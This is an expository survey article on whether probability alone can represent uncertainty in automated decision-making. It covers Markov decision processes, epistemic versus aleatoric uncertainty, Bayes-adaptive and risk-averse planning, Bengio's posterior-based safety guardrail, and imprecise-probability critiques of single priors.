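# Whether Probability Alone Can Represent Uncertainty in Automated Decision-Making

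## How a planning agent represents what it does not know

Decision-making under uncertainty, a field shared by artificial intelligence, operations research and control theory, studies how an agent should act when it cannot foresee the results of its actions. The agent may be a robot, an autopilot or a program that orders stock for a shop. Most such systems use probabilities to express what they do not know. They assign each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Researchers broadly accept this for dice, customer demand and sensor noise, but they disagree about whether it also suits ignorance, where the agent has little data or no correct model of its surroundings. Some have proposed richer mathematical objects for that case, and philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about whether anyone needs them.

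### Markov decision processes

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define it by five things: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. In their stock-control example, the state is the number of items on the shelf (at most two) and the action is how many to order. Customers want none, one or two items with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the example assumes these probabilities are known.

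A policy is a rule that tells the agent which action to take, given its state or its history. The return of one run is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. The expected return is the average return over all the runs the policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest possible expected return.

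Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent stands at a fork and can go left or right. Left leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state with probability 1 − p; right swaps the two. The good state pays 1, nothing else pays anything, and from either state the agent goes back to the fork. Let p be 0.6 and γ be 0.9, and write V for the expected return, from the fork, of an agent that always goes left. The good state is then worth 1 + 0.9V and the bad state 0.9V, so

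V = 0.9 × [0.6 × (1 + 0.9V) + 0.4 × 0.9V] = 0.54 + 0.81V

which gives V = 0.54 / 0.19, or about 2.84. The same sum for an agent that always goes right gives 0.36 / 0.19, about 1.89. Left is better. No cleverer scheme of alternating or tossing coins can beat it, because every MDP with finitely many states and actions, known probabilities and γ below 1 has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

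### When the agent cannot see the state

The agent at the fork always knows where it is, and a robot with a noisy sensor does not. The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) covers this case by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent then keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After taking action a and receiving observation o, it replaces the belief b with a new belief b′:

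b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here T holds the transition probabilities and Z the observation probabilities. The agent projects its old belief forward using the transition probabilities, multiplies the result for each state by the probability of the new observation in that state, and rescales so that everything sums to 1. Suppose a robot gives even odds that a fixed obstacle blocks a corridor, and its sensor is right 80% of the time. One "blocked" reading raises the belief to 0.8, and a second, independent one raises it to about 0.94. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, note that the belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that an agent that keeps it can forget the rest of its history and still choose optimally. Exact tracking often takes too much computation, though, so working robots carry a map, a scene graph or a memory buffer instead, and this summary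 need not be probabilistic. Engineers who depart from probability in this way do so to save computation, not because they think probability is the wrong tool. The belief represents the robot's uncertainty about the corridor, but the formula takes the sensor's 80% accuracy as given, so someone has to supply that figure.

### Randomness and ignorance

Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, separate two kinds of uncertainty with the example of an autonomous car. If the car is accelerated several times with the same force, it will reach a slightly different speed each time, because of complicated effects that nobody can measure well enough to predict. This is aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin *alea*, dice), which comes from randomness in the system and which more data will not remove. The engineers may also know only that the car's mass is between 950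 and 1,050 kg, in which case a net force of 3,000 newtons will give an acceleration somewhere between 2.86 and 3.16 metres per second squared. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More data could reduce it, since the car has only one mass and the engineers could find it by weighing the car.

The first kind of uncertainty clearly belongs in an MDP's transition probabilities, but where to represent the car's mass is less clear. Badings and colleagues argue that without further information about which masses are likelier, there is no logical justification for reasoning about the car's behaviour as if its mass were random. They add that if the engineers do have such likelihoods, a probabilistic model can represent the mass too, as Bayesian methods commonly do.

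Whether uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric depends on the model. Agrell, Dahl and Hafver (2021), in *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins*, point out that uncertainty about a coin flip is epistemic for someone who imagines a physical model that could predict it from the initial conditions, aleatoric for nearly everyone else, and a bit of both if the coin may be biased. Similarly, if a team adds wind and road surface to its model of the car, and sensors to measure them, data can reduce part of what the model had treated as random scatter. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the distinction as a decision about where to stop refining the model, "not a property of the world".

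A worse difficulty is that researchers disagree on how to measure either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, even after fixing the model. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a learner that must predict a yes-or-no outcome and has narrowed the possibilities to two: the answer is certainly yes, or it is certainly no. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if measured by how much the remaining hypotheses disagree, but almost zero if measured by how many remain. The paper also cites experiments in which standard estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of machine-learning methods. Methods meant to separate the two kinds therefore produced nearly the same ranking for both.

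A planning agent can still use a modest version of the distinction by asking whether, given its model, it could find out something that would change what it does. Agrell and colleagues keep the distinction for much the same reason. They want to study the effect of gathering information and to make decisions that hold up against what the agent does not know, but they use probability for both kinds of uncertainty. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026), a comparative review, treats the distinction as determining which modelling techniques are appropriate. That seems too strong, because a person can accept that the car's mass and its random scatter are different sorts of unknown and still describe both with the same mathematics.

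### What a wrong probability costs

The transition probabilities usually come from data. The natural procedure is to count how often each transition occurred, treat the frequencies as the true probabilities, and solve the resulting MDP. Grand-Clément warns that a policy that does well under the estimated probabilities may not do well under others, even close ones.

The fork shows how this can happen. The best action there switches at p = 0.5. Suppose the true p is 0.48, but the agent estimates 0.52 from its data. Because of this 0.04 error, the agent goes left instead of right and expects a return of 2.46. It actually gets 2.27, while going right would have earned it 2.46.

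The loss is only about 8% of the return, however, and it is even smaller if the true p is closer to 0.5. Nilim and El Ghaoui write in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal solutions are very sensitive to the transition probabilities, and Badings and colleagues say the same of optimal policies. For each such claim, it matters whether the action or the return is sensitive, because when two actions are nearly tied, a tiny error can change which one the agent chooses with little effect on the return.

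Errors do serious damage when they compound. For example, suppose a machine can run fast or slow. Running slow yields a reward of 0.4 per period forever. Running fast yields 1 per period, but after each period the machine breaks with probability 1 − q and yields nothing from then on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, running slow is worth 0.4 / 0.01 = 40, and running fast is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99q).

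| Survival probability q | Value of running fast | Value of running slow | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97 | 25.2 | 40 | slow |
| 0.98 | 33.6 | 40 | slow |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 40 | fast |

An agent that estimates q at 0.99 when it is really 0.97 will run the machine fast, expecting 50.3 but getting 25.2, when it could have had a certain 40. The data need not be terrible to cause this mistake. If the true q is 0.97 and the agent has records of 100 periods of fast running, there is about a 19% chance that the records contain at most one breakdown, which is few enough to make the agent choose wrongly.

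The table also shows that an estimate of q can be right on average and still give a biased estimate of the value. Suppose the true q is 0.98 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.97 or 0.99. The corresponding values, 25.2 and 50.3, average to 37.7, well above the true 33.6. Errors that cancel in the probabilities need not cancel in the returns, because the returns depend non-linearly on the probabilities. Mannor, Simester and colleagues derived approximate formulas for this bias and the associated variance in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, and ran supporting experiments on artificial examples and a mail-order firm's transaction database.

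Optimisation then makes things worse, because an agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value is overestimated. If twenty actions are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, the chosen action's value will be overestimated by almost 1.9 standard errors on average. *A Markov process approach to untangling intention versus execution in tennis* (2021) describes this problem in a model of tennis rallies. The optimised player kept choosing shots that led to court positions with a nearly certain win, and the paper attributes part of this apparent success to the policy exploiting small sampling errors in the simulated transition probabilities.

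### The question, and the answers on offer

So an agent that forgets that its probabilities are estimates can go badly wrong, and few people on any side would defend forgetting it. They differ over what the agent should carry around instead. One option is to treat the unknown quantity (the car's mass, the machine's survival rate) as one more hidden part of the state, give it an initial probability distribution and let the belief update do the rest. Epistemic uncertainty then becomes more probability. The other option starts from the worry that the designer would be making that initial distribution up, and looks for a form of representation that does not demand one. The main positions are these:

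- The single-probability view puts a prior distribution over the possible models and updates it by Bayes' rule; a typical case in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) is a Dirichlet prior, which the agent updates by counting the transitions it observes.
- The credal-set view keeps a whole set of probability distributions, and in planning this leads to MDPs whose transition probabilities the agent knows only to lie within a set.
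- Infra-Bayesianism builds a theory of learning on such sets, for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment.
- Possibility theory grades how compatible each event is with what the agent knows, and can work with a bare ordering in place of numbers.
- The theory of belief functions assigns evidence to groups of outcomes without dividing it among the members of the group.

### From 1921 to the expert systems

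The argument predates computers. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Economists still use the term Knightian uncertainty, now another name for ambiguity, which is a lack of information about the relevant probabilities. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* instead lists the term among the names for a broader doubt about whether the analyst has the right variables and the right class of model. Also in 1921, John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability*, which argued that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs of them cannot even be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise probability warns against counting Keynes too quickly as an early proponent, since the *Treatise* treats probability as a logical relation between propositions,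 not as strength of belief.

MDPs came out of operations research in the late 1940s and the 1950s, when the typical problem was managing an inventory over time. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave the single-probability view its best-known foundation, a theorem that derives one probability function from consistent preferences. Others continued to doubt that view. I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime code-breaker, thought that most subjective probabilities belong only to some interval, but was willing to use precise numbers for convenience. From 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi went further, holding that declining to name a number can be a considered judgement that the evidence does not warrant one, even when a person is clear about their own opinion. Levi represented such a state by a convex set of probability functions. Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, meanwhile, developed belief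 functions and a rule for combining separate bodies of evidence.

The debate over probability entered artificial intelligence through expert systems, programs that reasoned from rules written by specialists. MYCIN, a medical program built at Stanford in the 1970s, attached "certainty factors" to its rules instead of probabilities. One motive for such alternatives was that a full probability distribution over n yes-or-no findings needs 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, which is more than a billion for thirty findings. By the 1980s, certainty factors, belief functions and Lotfi Zadeh's possibility theory were all competing with probability. Peter Cheeseman published a defence of probability in 1985, and in 1988 Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* showed how to reduce the number of probabilities needed with Bayesian networks, which record only the direct dependencies between variables.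 This largely solved the problem of size, but did much less to help people without data choose the numbers that were still needed.

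## The case that one probability distribution is enough

Defenders of the single-probability view accept that probabilities are hard to choose without data, but they hold that an agent has to choose them anyway, because any other way of handling uncertainty leads to decisions that are bad by the agent's own standards. They cite several theorems from the 1920s to the 1950s, which start from assumptions about betting, preference, logic and avoiding needless loss.

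### The theorems

Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s treated a degree of belief as a price. On their account, an agent that believes in rain to degree 0.6 will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and will also sell such a ticket for 60p. If it also believes in a dry day to degree 0.5, a bookmaker can sell it a rain ticket and a dry-day ticket for £1.10 together. Exactly one of them pays out, so the agent gets £1 back and loses 10p whatever the weather. If its degrees of belief were 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker could buy both tickets from it for 90p and collect £1. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a combination of bets that guarantees a loss. An agent's prices allow a Dutch book if and only if they break the rules of probability.

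The betting argument assumes that the agent will buy and sell at the same price. An agent that buys rain tickets only below 40p and sells them only above 70p can avoid a guaranteed loss, and critics of the single-probability view think such a gap is the right response to ignorance. De Finetti also had an argument that needs no bets. He penalised each degree of belief by its squared distance from the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0. Degrees of 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for a dry day give a total penalty of 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it does not. Degrees of 0.55 and 0.45 give lower penalties in both cases, 0.405 and 0.605. For any degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, some alternative has a lower penalty whatever happens. But this argument also assumes that each belief is a single number.

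Savage's 1954 theorem starts from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act determines what the agent gets in each possible state of the world. Savage assumed that the agent can rank any two acts and that its rankings are transitive. His best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same results whenever some event fails to happen, those shared results must not affect which act the agent prefers. In Savage's example, a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win, should buy it without waiting to find out. The other axioms keep tastes separate from beliefs, rule out an agent that is indifferent between all acts, and require that the states divide finely enough to measure the probability of any event. From these axioms Savage derived exactly one probability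 function, and a utility scale, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

Most of the dispute concerns two of these axioms. One requires an agent to rank a bet on a country's next election against every gamble on a coin, even if the agent has never heard of the country, and critics ask why it should have to. They also object to the sure-thing principle, which many people violate in choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961.

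In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox argued for probability without appealing to decisions. Cox assumed that the plausibility of a proposition is a real number, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibilities of A and of B given A. Cox also required that two valid ways of working out the same plausibility agree. Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, an agent can rescale its plausibilities to obey the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule. The original proof had a gap, because the result can fail when there are only finitely many propositions. The mathematician Jeff Paris later stated the extra assumption that repairs it, roughly that plausibilities come in arbitrarily fine gradations. The theorem does not cover possibility theory or belief functions, because they use two numbers for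 each proposition and so reject Cox's first assumption.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, concerns decision rules, which specify an action for every set of data the agent might see. Each rule has an expected loss in each possible state of the world. Wald called a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. When there are finitely many states, and under mild technical conditions, every admissible rule minimises expected loss for some prior. A graph shows why when there are two states. Each rule is a point, with its expected loss in one state on the horizontal axis and its expected loss in the other on the vertical axis. Because the agent can choose between rules at random, the points fill a convex region, and the admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line touches the region without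 cutting it, and the line's slope gives the ratio of the two probabilities in a prior for which that rule minimises expected loss.

Wald favoured minimax, which picks the rule whose largest expected loss is smallest, and did not conclude that everyone should hold a prior. Under the same conditions, though, the minimax rule is the best response to a particular prior, called the least favourable prior. So an agent that refuses to name a prior but avoids inadmissible rules behaves as if it had one. The theorem does not identify the right prior, and it allows the agent to behave as if it had different priors in different problems.

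### How much evidence lies behind a number

A common objection is that a probability of 0.5 looks the same whether it rests on 500 coin tosses or on no evidence. Defenders reply that 0.5 only summarizes the agent's distribution, which differs between the two cases. Suppose the agent describes its uncertainty about a coin's chance of heads with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The probability of heads on the next toss is a / (a + b). Each head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. Beta(1,1), which treats all chances of heads as equally likely, becomes Beta(251,251) after 250 heads and 250 tails, and both distributions give a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss.

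| | Beta(1,1) | Beta(251,251) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of the chance of heads | 0.289 | 0.022 |
| Probability of heads after one more head | 0.667 | 0.501 |
| Probability that the next two tosses are both heads | 0.333 | 0.250 |

The two agents assign the same probabilities to the next toss, but they learn at very different rates and would accept different bets on two tosses. Each has a single probability distribution over sequences of tosses, and that distribution already reflects how much evidence the agent has.

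*Representing credal imprecision* (Lassiter, 2019) puts the reply in general form using a hierarchical model, in which the probability of an event depends on other quantities that the agent is also uncertain about. In its example, football teams A and B each have a skill level, their performance on the day varies around that level, and the team that performs better wins. Someone who knows nothing about the teams gives both the same broad distribution of skill, and so gives A a 0.5 probability of winning. Someone who has seen each team win 15 of 30 matches also gives A a probability of 0.5, but has a much narrower distribution for the difference in the teams' skill. The model is related to, but simpler than, the TrueSkill system that Microsoft uses to match players in online games.

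Lassiter also argues that sets of probabilities do worse at learning from ignorance. Suppose a set containing every Beta prior represents total ignorance about a coin, and each member is updated by Bayes' rule after 150 heads in 300 tosses. One member is now roughly Beta(150.1, 10¹⁴), which makes the next head almost impossible, and another makes it almost certain. The probabilities for heads ranged from 0 to 1 before the tosses and, apart from the two endpoints, still do. By contrast, the single prior Beta(1,1) becomes Beta(151,151), which is concentrated near 1/2. The set fails to learn because the update never gives less weight to members that predicted the data badly. Adding weights would fix this, but a weighted set is a hierarchical model. Starting from a smaller set also works, though Lassiter objects that this means pretending to know something.

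The same objection applies to the Beta(1,1) prior. Critics say that a precise prior commits the agent to a very specific way of learning that its evidence does not justify, and Lassiter partly accepts this, saying the criticism "still hits home". The defence is that nobody can learn without assumptions, and that the effect of early assumptions fades with more data. Beta(1,1) and Beta(10,1) initially give heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.91, but after 150 heads in 300 tosses they give 0.5 and 0.51. This is a good answer for an agent that can toss the coin 300 times before anything depends on it, but it helps little if the agent has to act after three tosses.

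### Planning in order to learn

In a sequential problem, the amount of evidence can change what the agent does now. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.55, and an untried action gives a reward of either 1 or 0, with unknown probability. If the agent has one period left, it should take the 0.55 whether its belief about the untried action's probability of success is Beta(1,1) or Beta(251,251), because the expected reward is 0.5 under both.

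With two periods left, the beliefs lead to different choices. Under Beta(1,1), the untried action pays 0.5 on average in the first period. Half the time it succeeds, the estimate rises to 0.667 and the agent repeats it. Otherwise the agent goes back to the safe action. The total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

which beats the 1.10 from playing safe twice. With three periods the totals are 1.725 and 1.65. Under Beta(251,251), one success raises the estimate only to 0.501, so the agent would return to the safe action whatever happened, and two periods that began with the experiment would be worth 1.05. An agent that simply maximises expected reward therefore explores when it has something to learn, and does not when it hasn't.

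The Bayes-adaptive MDP extends this calculation to any MDP with unknown transition probabilities. As *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it, the agent plans over hyperstates, each of which combines the ordinary state s with a belief b about the model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for the best achievable value:

V(s, b) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) V(s′, b′) ]

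R is the reward, P(s′ | s, b, a) is the probability of moving to s′, averaged over the possible models and weighted by the agent's belief in each, and b′ is the belief after updating on the move by Bayes' rule. The value of information enters through b′, so the designer does not have to add a curiosity bonus. The resulting policy is optimal only relative to the prior. If the prior is strongly against an untried action, the agent may never try it and so never discover its mistake. If the prior gives the true model zero probability, no amount of data will raise it.

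Almost nobody can solve the equation exactly. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that the number of hyperstates grows exponentially with the planning horizon. An agent with ten states and four actions faces up to 40 combinations of action and next state at each step, so looking ten steps ahead means considering up to about 10¹⁶ sequences. Some sequences produce the same counts, but too few to make the sum manageable. Continuous or structured models add a further problem because even computing the posterior is often intractable, as *VariBAD* (2019) points out.

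Practical methods approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) presents a method that searches forward through simulated futures and saves time by not updating the posterior within each simulation. It converges to the Bayes-optimal policy as the number of samples goes to infinity. VariBAD trains a neural network to act in a roughly Bayes-adaptive way, so the agent doesn't have to plan when it is used. Posterior sampling takes even less computation. The agent draws one model from its posterior, acts for a while as if that model were true, and then draws again. It is fair to criticize these agents for not doing what the theory recommends, but agents that plan with sets of distributions have to approximate too.

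### Adding caution

Maximising expected value gives no preference to a steady policy over one that does very well under most models and very badly under a few, if their averages match. A designer who dislikes this can keep the posterior and summarise it differently. In the machine example, running slowly earns 40 in total, while running fast earns 25.2, 33.6 or 50.3, depending on whether the machine's survival probability is 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. If the posterior gives those three values probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, running fast earns about 43 on average, so an agent that maximises expected return runs fast.

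Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a risk measure from finance, averages only the bad end of the distribution. For returns, CVaR at level α is the average over the worst 1 − α of the probability. At α = 0.8 that means the worst fifth, which for fast running is a tenth at 25.2 and another tenth at 33.6, so the CVaR is 29.4. Slow running earns 40 under every model, so its CVaR is 40, and the cautious agent runs the machine slowly. At α = 0 CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. In general,

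CVaR(X) = maxₓ { x − E[(x − X)⁺] / (1 − α) }

where (·)⁺ turns negative numbers into zero. In the example the maximum is at x = 33.6, and 33.6 − (0.1 × 8.4) / 0.2 gives 29.4 again.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR to the posterior at every step of the planning calculation. They prove that this tends to underestimate a policy's true value, by an amount that grows with α and shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. The agent therefore becomes less cautious as it learns, without manual adjustment. By their formula, at α = 0.8 the one-step underestimate, before discounting, is about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the next state's value, divided by the square root of the number of visits. This is 0.14 standard deviations after 100 visits and 0.07 after 400.

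An agent's pessimism about what it does not know may not fade fast enough if the agent has to explore. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces CVaR with a quantile of the posterior. A low quantile makes the agent pessimistic about what it does not know, while a high one makes it optimistic and so draws it towards unfamiliar actions. The algorithm starts with a low quantile and raises it over time, especially for actions the agent has rarely tried, because in the paper's simulations a fixed low quantile could leave the agent stuck near its starting point.

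*A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ma, Chen and Xu, 2024) lets a designer set caution about models separately from caution about chance. It applies an inner risk measure to the randomness within each model and an outer one to the posterior over models. If both are plain averages, this gives the Bayes-adaptive MDP. Other choices can yield models that guard against the worst distribution in a set. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also applies a risk measure to the posterior, for objectives that need not be a sum of costs.

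Accounting for uncertainty about the model can make planning harder to compute. Ordinary planning works backwards, finding the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) examines which risk measures over models allow this method when the true model is unknown but fixed. Among measures that depend only on the distribution of returns and never rank a uniformly better return lower, only the worst case and the best case do. CVaR and the plain average do not. In the paper's example, a process earns 1 per period and continues with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, its expected value is 1.386, but putting that value into the backward calculation gives 1.347. The two differ because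 each period of survival is evidence that the unknown probability is high, and the ordinary state does not record that evidence.

Including the belief in the state, as the Bayes-adaptive MDP does, corrects the calculation for the average but again makes the number of hyperstates grow too quickly. Wang and Zhou's step-by-step CVaR avoids this growth by acting as if a new model were drawn at every step, which makes it a different objective from CVaR over the whole return. The two kinds of objective can differ widely when the measure is a quantile. To guarantee a value with 90% posterior probability in a ten-state problem, Song and colleagues' step-by-step method uses roughly the 1% quantile at each state, which is much more cautious than the 10% the designer asked for.

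Whether an agent that uses CVaR still fits the single-probability view is partly a matter of definition. It has one posterior and updates it by Bayes' rule, but it no longer maximises expected utility, so Savage's theorem no longer justifies its choices. CVaR also equals the lowest expected return over a set of distributions, those that raise no model's posterior probability by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α), which is 5 in the machine example. The worst of these gives half its weight to a survival probability of 0.97 and half to 0.98, for an expected return of 29.4. A defender can answer that nobody had to invent this set, since it follows from the posterior and one number for caution. This is a real advantage if the posterior can be trusted.

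Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, address that proviso with Wald's least favourable prior. They study the CVaR of regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a benchmark policy, and ask how small a learner can keep it under the prior that makes the task hardest. They get an upper bound from an algorithm that uses no prior, because under any prior the best possible learner does at least as well as that algorithm. This bound does not depend on choosing the right prior, but deriving it requires considering all priors.

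### A safety programme built on a posterior

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has made the Bayesian posterior the basis of a research programme on AI safety. In the talk *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, Bengio describes a robot in front of two doors, with two equally likely theories that both fit its data. On one theory, going left kills people and going right leads to cake. On the other, left leads to cake and right is harmless. If the robot picks one theory at random and acts on it, it has a 25% chance of killing people, whereas if it keeps both theories it goes right, which is safe on either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the same case against training methods that look for the single best-fitting explanation, since they can leave a system confident in just one of several good theories.

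Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, turned the idea into a bound on the probability that an action causes harm. They multiply each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts, pick the theory with the largest product, and use that theory's predicted probability of harm as the bound. Suppose three theories have posterior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and predict harm with probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.006, 0.06 and 0.05, so the bound is the second theory's 0.2, which is higher than the posterior average of 0.116.

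With enough independent data, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. If another theory has the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, it must predict at least as much harm as the true one, so its estimate can serve as an upper limit. The bound requires a prior that gave the true theory some weight, and it holds only after some number of observations that the theorem does not specify. Using the bound also departs from expected value, since the decision rests on one worrying but plausible theory.

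*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), the programme's latest statement, proposes a system called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that answers questions with approximate posterior probabilities and has no goals of its own. The training data separate established facts from claims, so an article asserting X is recorded as "this source asserted X", and the predictor estimates whether X is true. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it does not, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. For instance, if answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the odds would rise about tenfold.

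Bengio and colleagues' main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause serious harm despite the guardrail. The chance is at most the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss before training begins, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that the factor is small because nothing in training rewards such errors. Both arguments concern a design that does not fully exist yet. For example, Bengio and colleagues specify what the step that sorts facts from claims must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

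The guarantee is also relative to the posterior. It covers a predictor that deviates from the posterior in a dangerous direction, but not errors caused by too little data. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the prior is bad or the model class does not fit, and that their theorems do not establish whether a finite dataset contains enough information for the posterior to reflect a given hazard.

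## The argument that one distribution cannot express ignorance

Critics of the single-probability view mostly object to the prior. They make three complaints, which writers on the subject often run together:

- One distribution misdescribes the agent's evidence, because it gives definite odds where the agent has no grounds for any.
- Acting on one distribution leads to bad decisions.
- Choosing one distribution is impractical, because designers have no dependable way to arrive at it.

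None of these implies the others. A designer could think a single distribution represents ignorance poorly and still use one because it earns more reward. For this reason, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, separate how well a method represents ignorance from how well it guides decisions. They allow that sets of probabilities may represent ignorance better, but in their coin-betting simulations an agent with a single flat prior won more on average than agents with sets.

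### The same 50% from no throws and from 500

Radzvilas and colleagues illustrate the objection about 500 coin tosses with an oddly shaped object that has sides marked A and B. It is something like a gömböc, a solid that rolls back upright however someone puts it down. A player who knows nothing about how the object falls gives A a probability of 50% on the next throw. A trustworthy friend then reports getting A in half of 500 earlier games, and the player's probability for A stays at 50%.

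Philosophers distinguish the weight of evidence, which is how much of it there is, from its balance, which is how far it favours one hypothesis over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) notes that evidence can be balanced because there is too little of it or because pieces of it conflict. According to the argument from weight, an accurate representation of belief should change when the weight of the evidence changes a great deal. The player's probability does not change, so it does not accurately represent what the player believes.

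Defenders can reply that the second premise is true of the single number but not of the whole distribution, as the Beta distributions show. The argument still works against anyone who passes on only the single number. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, compares two coins that each came up heads in half their flips, one flipped twice and the other 2 million times. Maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the chance of heads that makes the data most probable, gives 1/2 for both, so a planner that receives only these estimates cannot distinguish the coins.

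Critics make a more careful version of the argument with an example from the economist David Schmeidler, who compared a coin that long testing had shown to be fair with a coin nobody knew anything about. According to Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, a Bayesian would probably give 50-50 odds for both, but for the unknown coin would do so "with a shrug of one's shoulders". A full distribution for the unknown coin, however, also fixes precise probabilities for longer runs of tosses. Statisticians who know nothing about a coin use both the flat prior Beta(1,1) and Beta(½,½), and both give a 50% chance of heads on the next toss. Under the flat prior, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely in the next 100 tosses, so the probability of at least 90 heads is 11/101, or about 11%. Under Beta(½,½), it is about 21%. Someone who knows nothing about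 the coin has no reason to prefer 11% to 21%, but must still settle on some precise probability to use a single distribution. Gilboa and Marinacci conclude that the Bayesian approach cannot express ignorance, since the agent must state a belief whenever asked and may never answer "I don't know".

### Neutral between which possibilities?

The usual justification for the player's 50% is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the agent has no reason to distinguish. But the result depends on how the agent divides up the possibilities. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and nobody knows anything else about it. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less?

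| Quantity spread evenly | "Side at most 0.5 m" means | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side, 0 to 1 m | side at most 0.5 m | 1/2 |
| Area of a face, 0 to 1 m² | area at most 0.25 m² | 1/4 |
| Volume, 0 to 1 m³ | volume at most 0.125 m³ | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes and the same lack of information. Spreading probability evenly over the k-th power of the side gives (1/2)ᵏ, so a suitable k will produce any answer strictly between 0 and 1. Redescribing the cubes therefore changes the probabilities, which would not happen if an even spread expressed pure ignorance. An even spread over sides reflects an opinion about sides.

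The problem arises in real models too. Bradley (2019), in *Imprecise Probabilities*, mentions two quantities in cloud modelling, the speed at which ice falls and the time it stays in the cloud. If a cloud is 2 km deep and ice falls at 1 to 2 metres per second, it takes 1,000 to 2,000 seconds to fall through. An even spread over speeds gives a 50% probability that the speed is at most 1.5 metres per second, but an even spread over times gives about 67% for the same claim.

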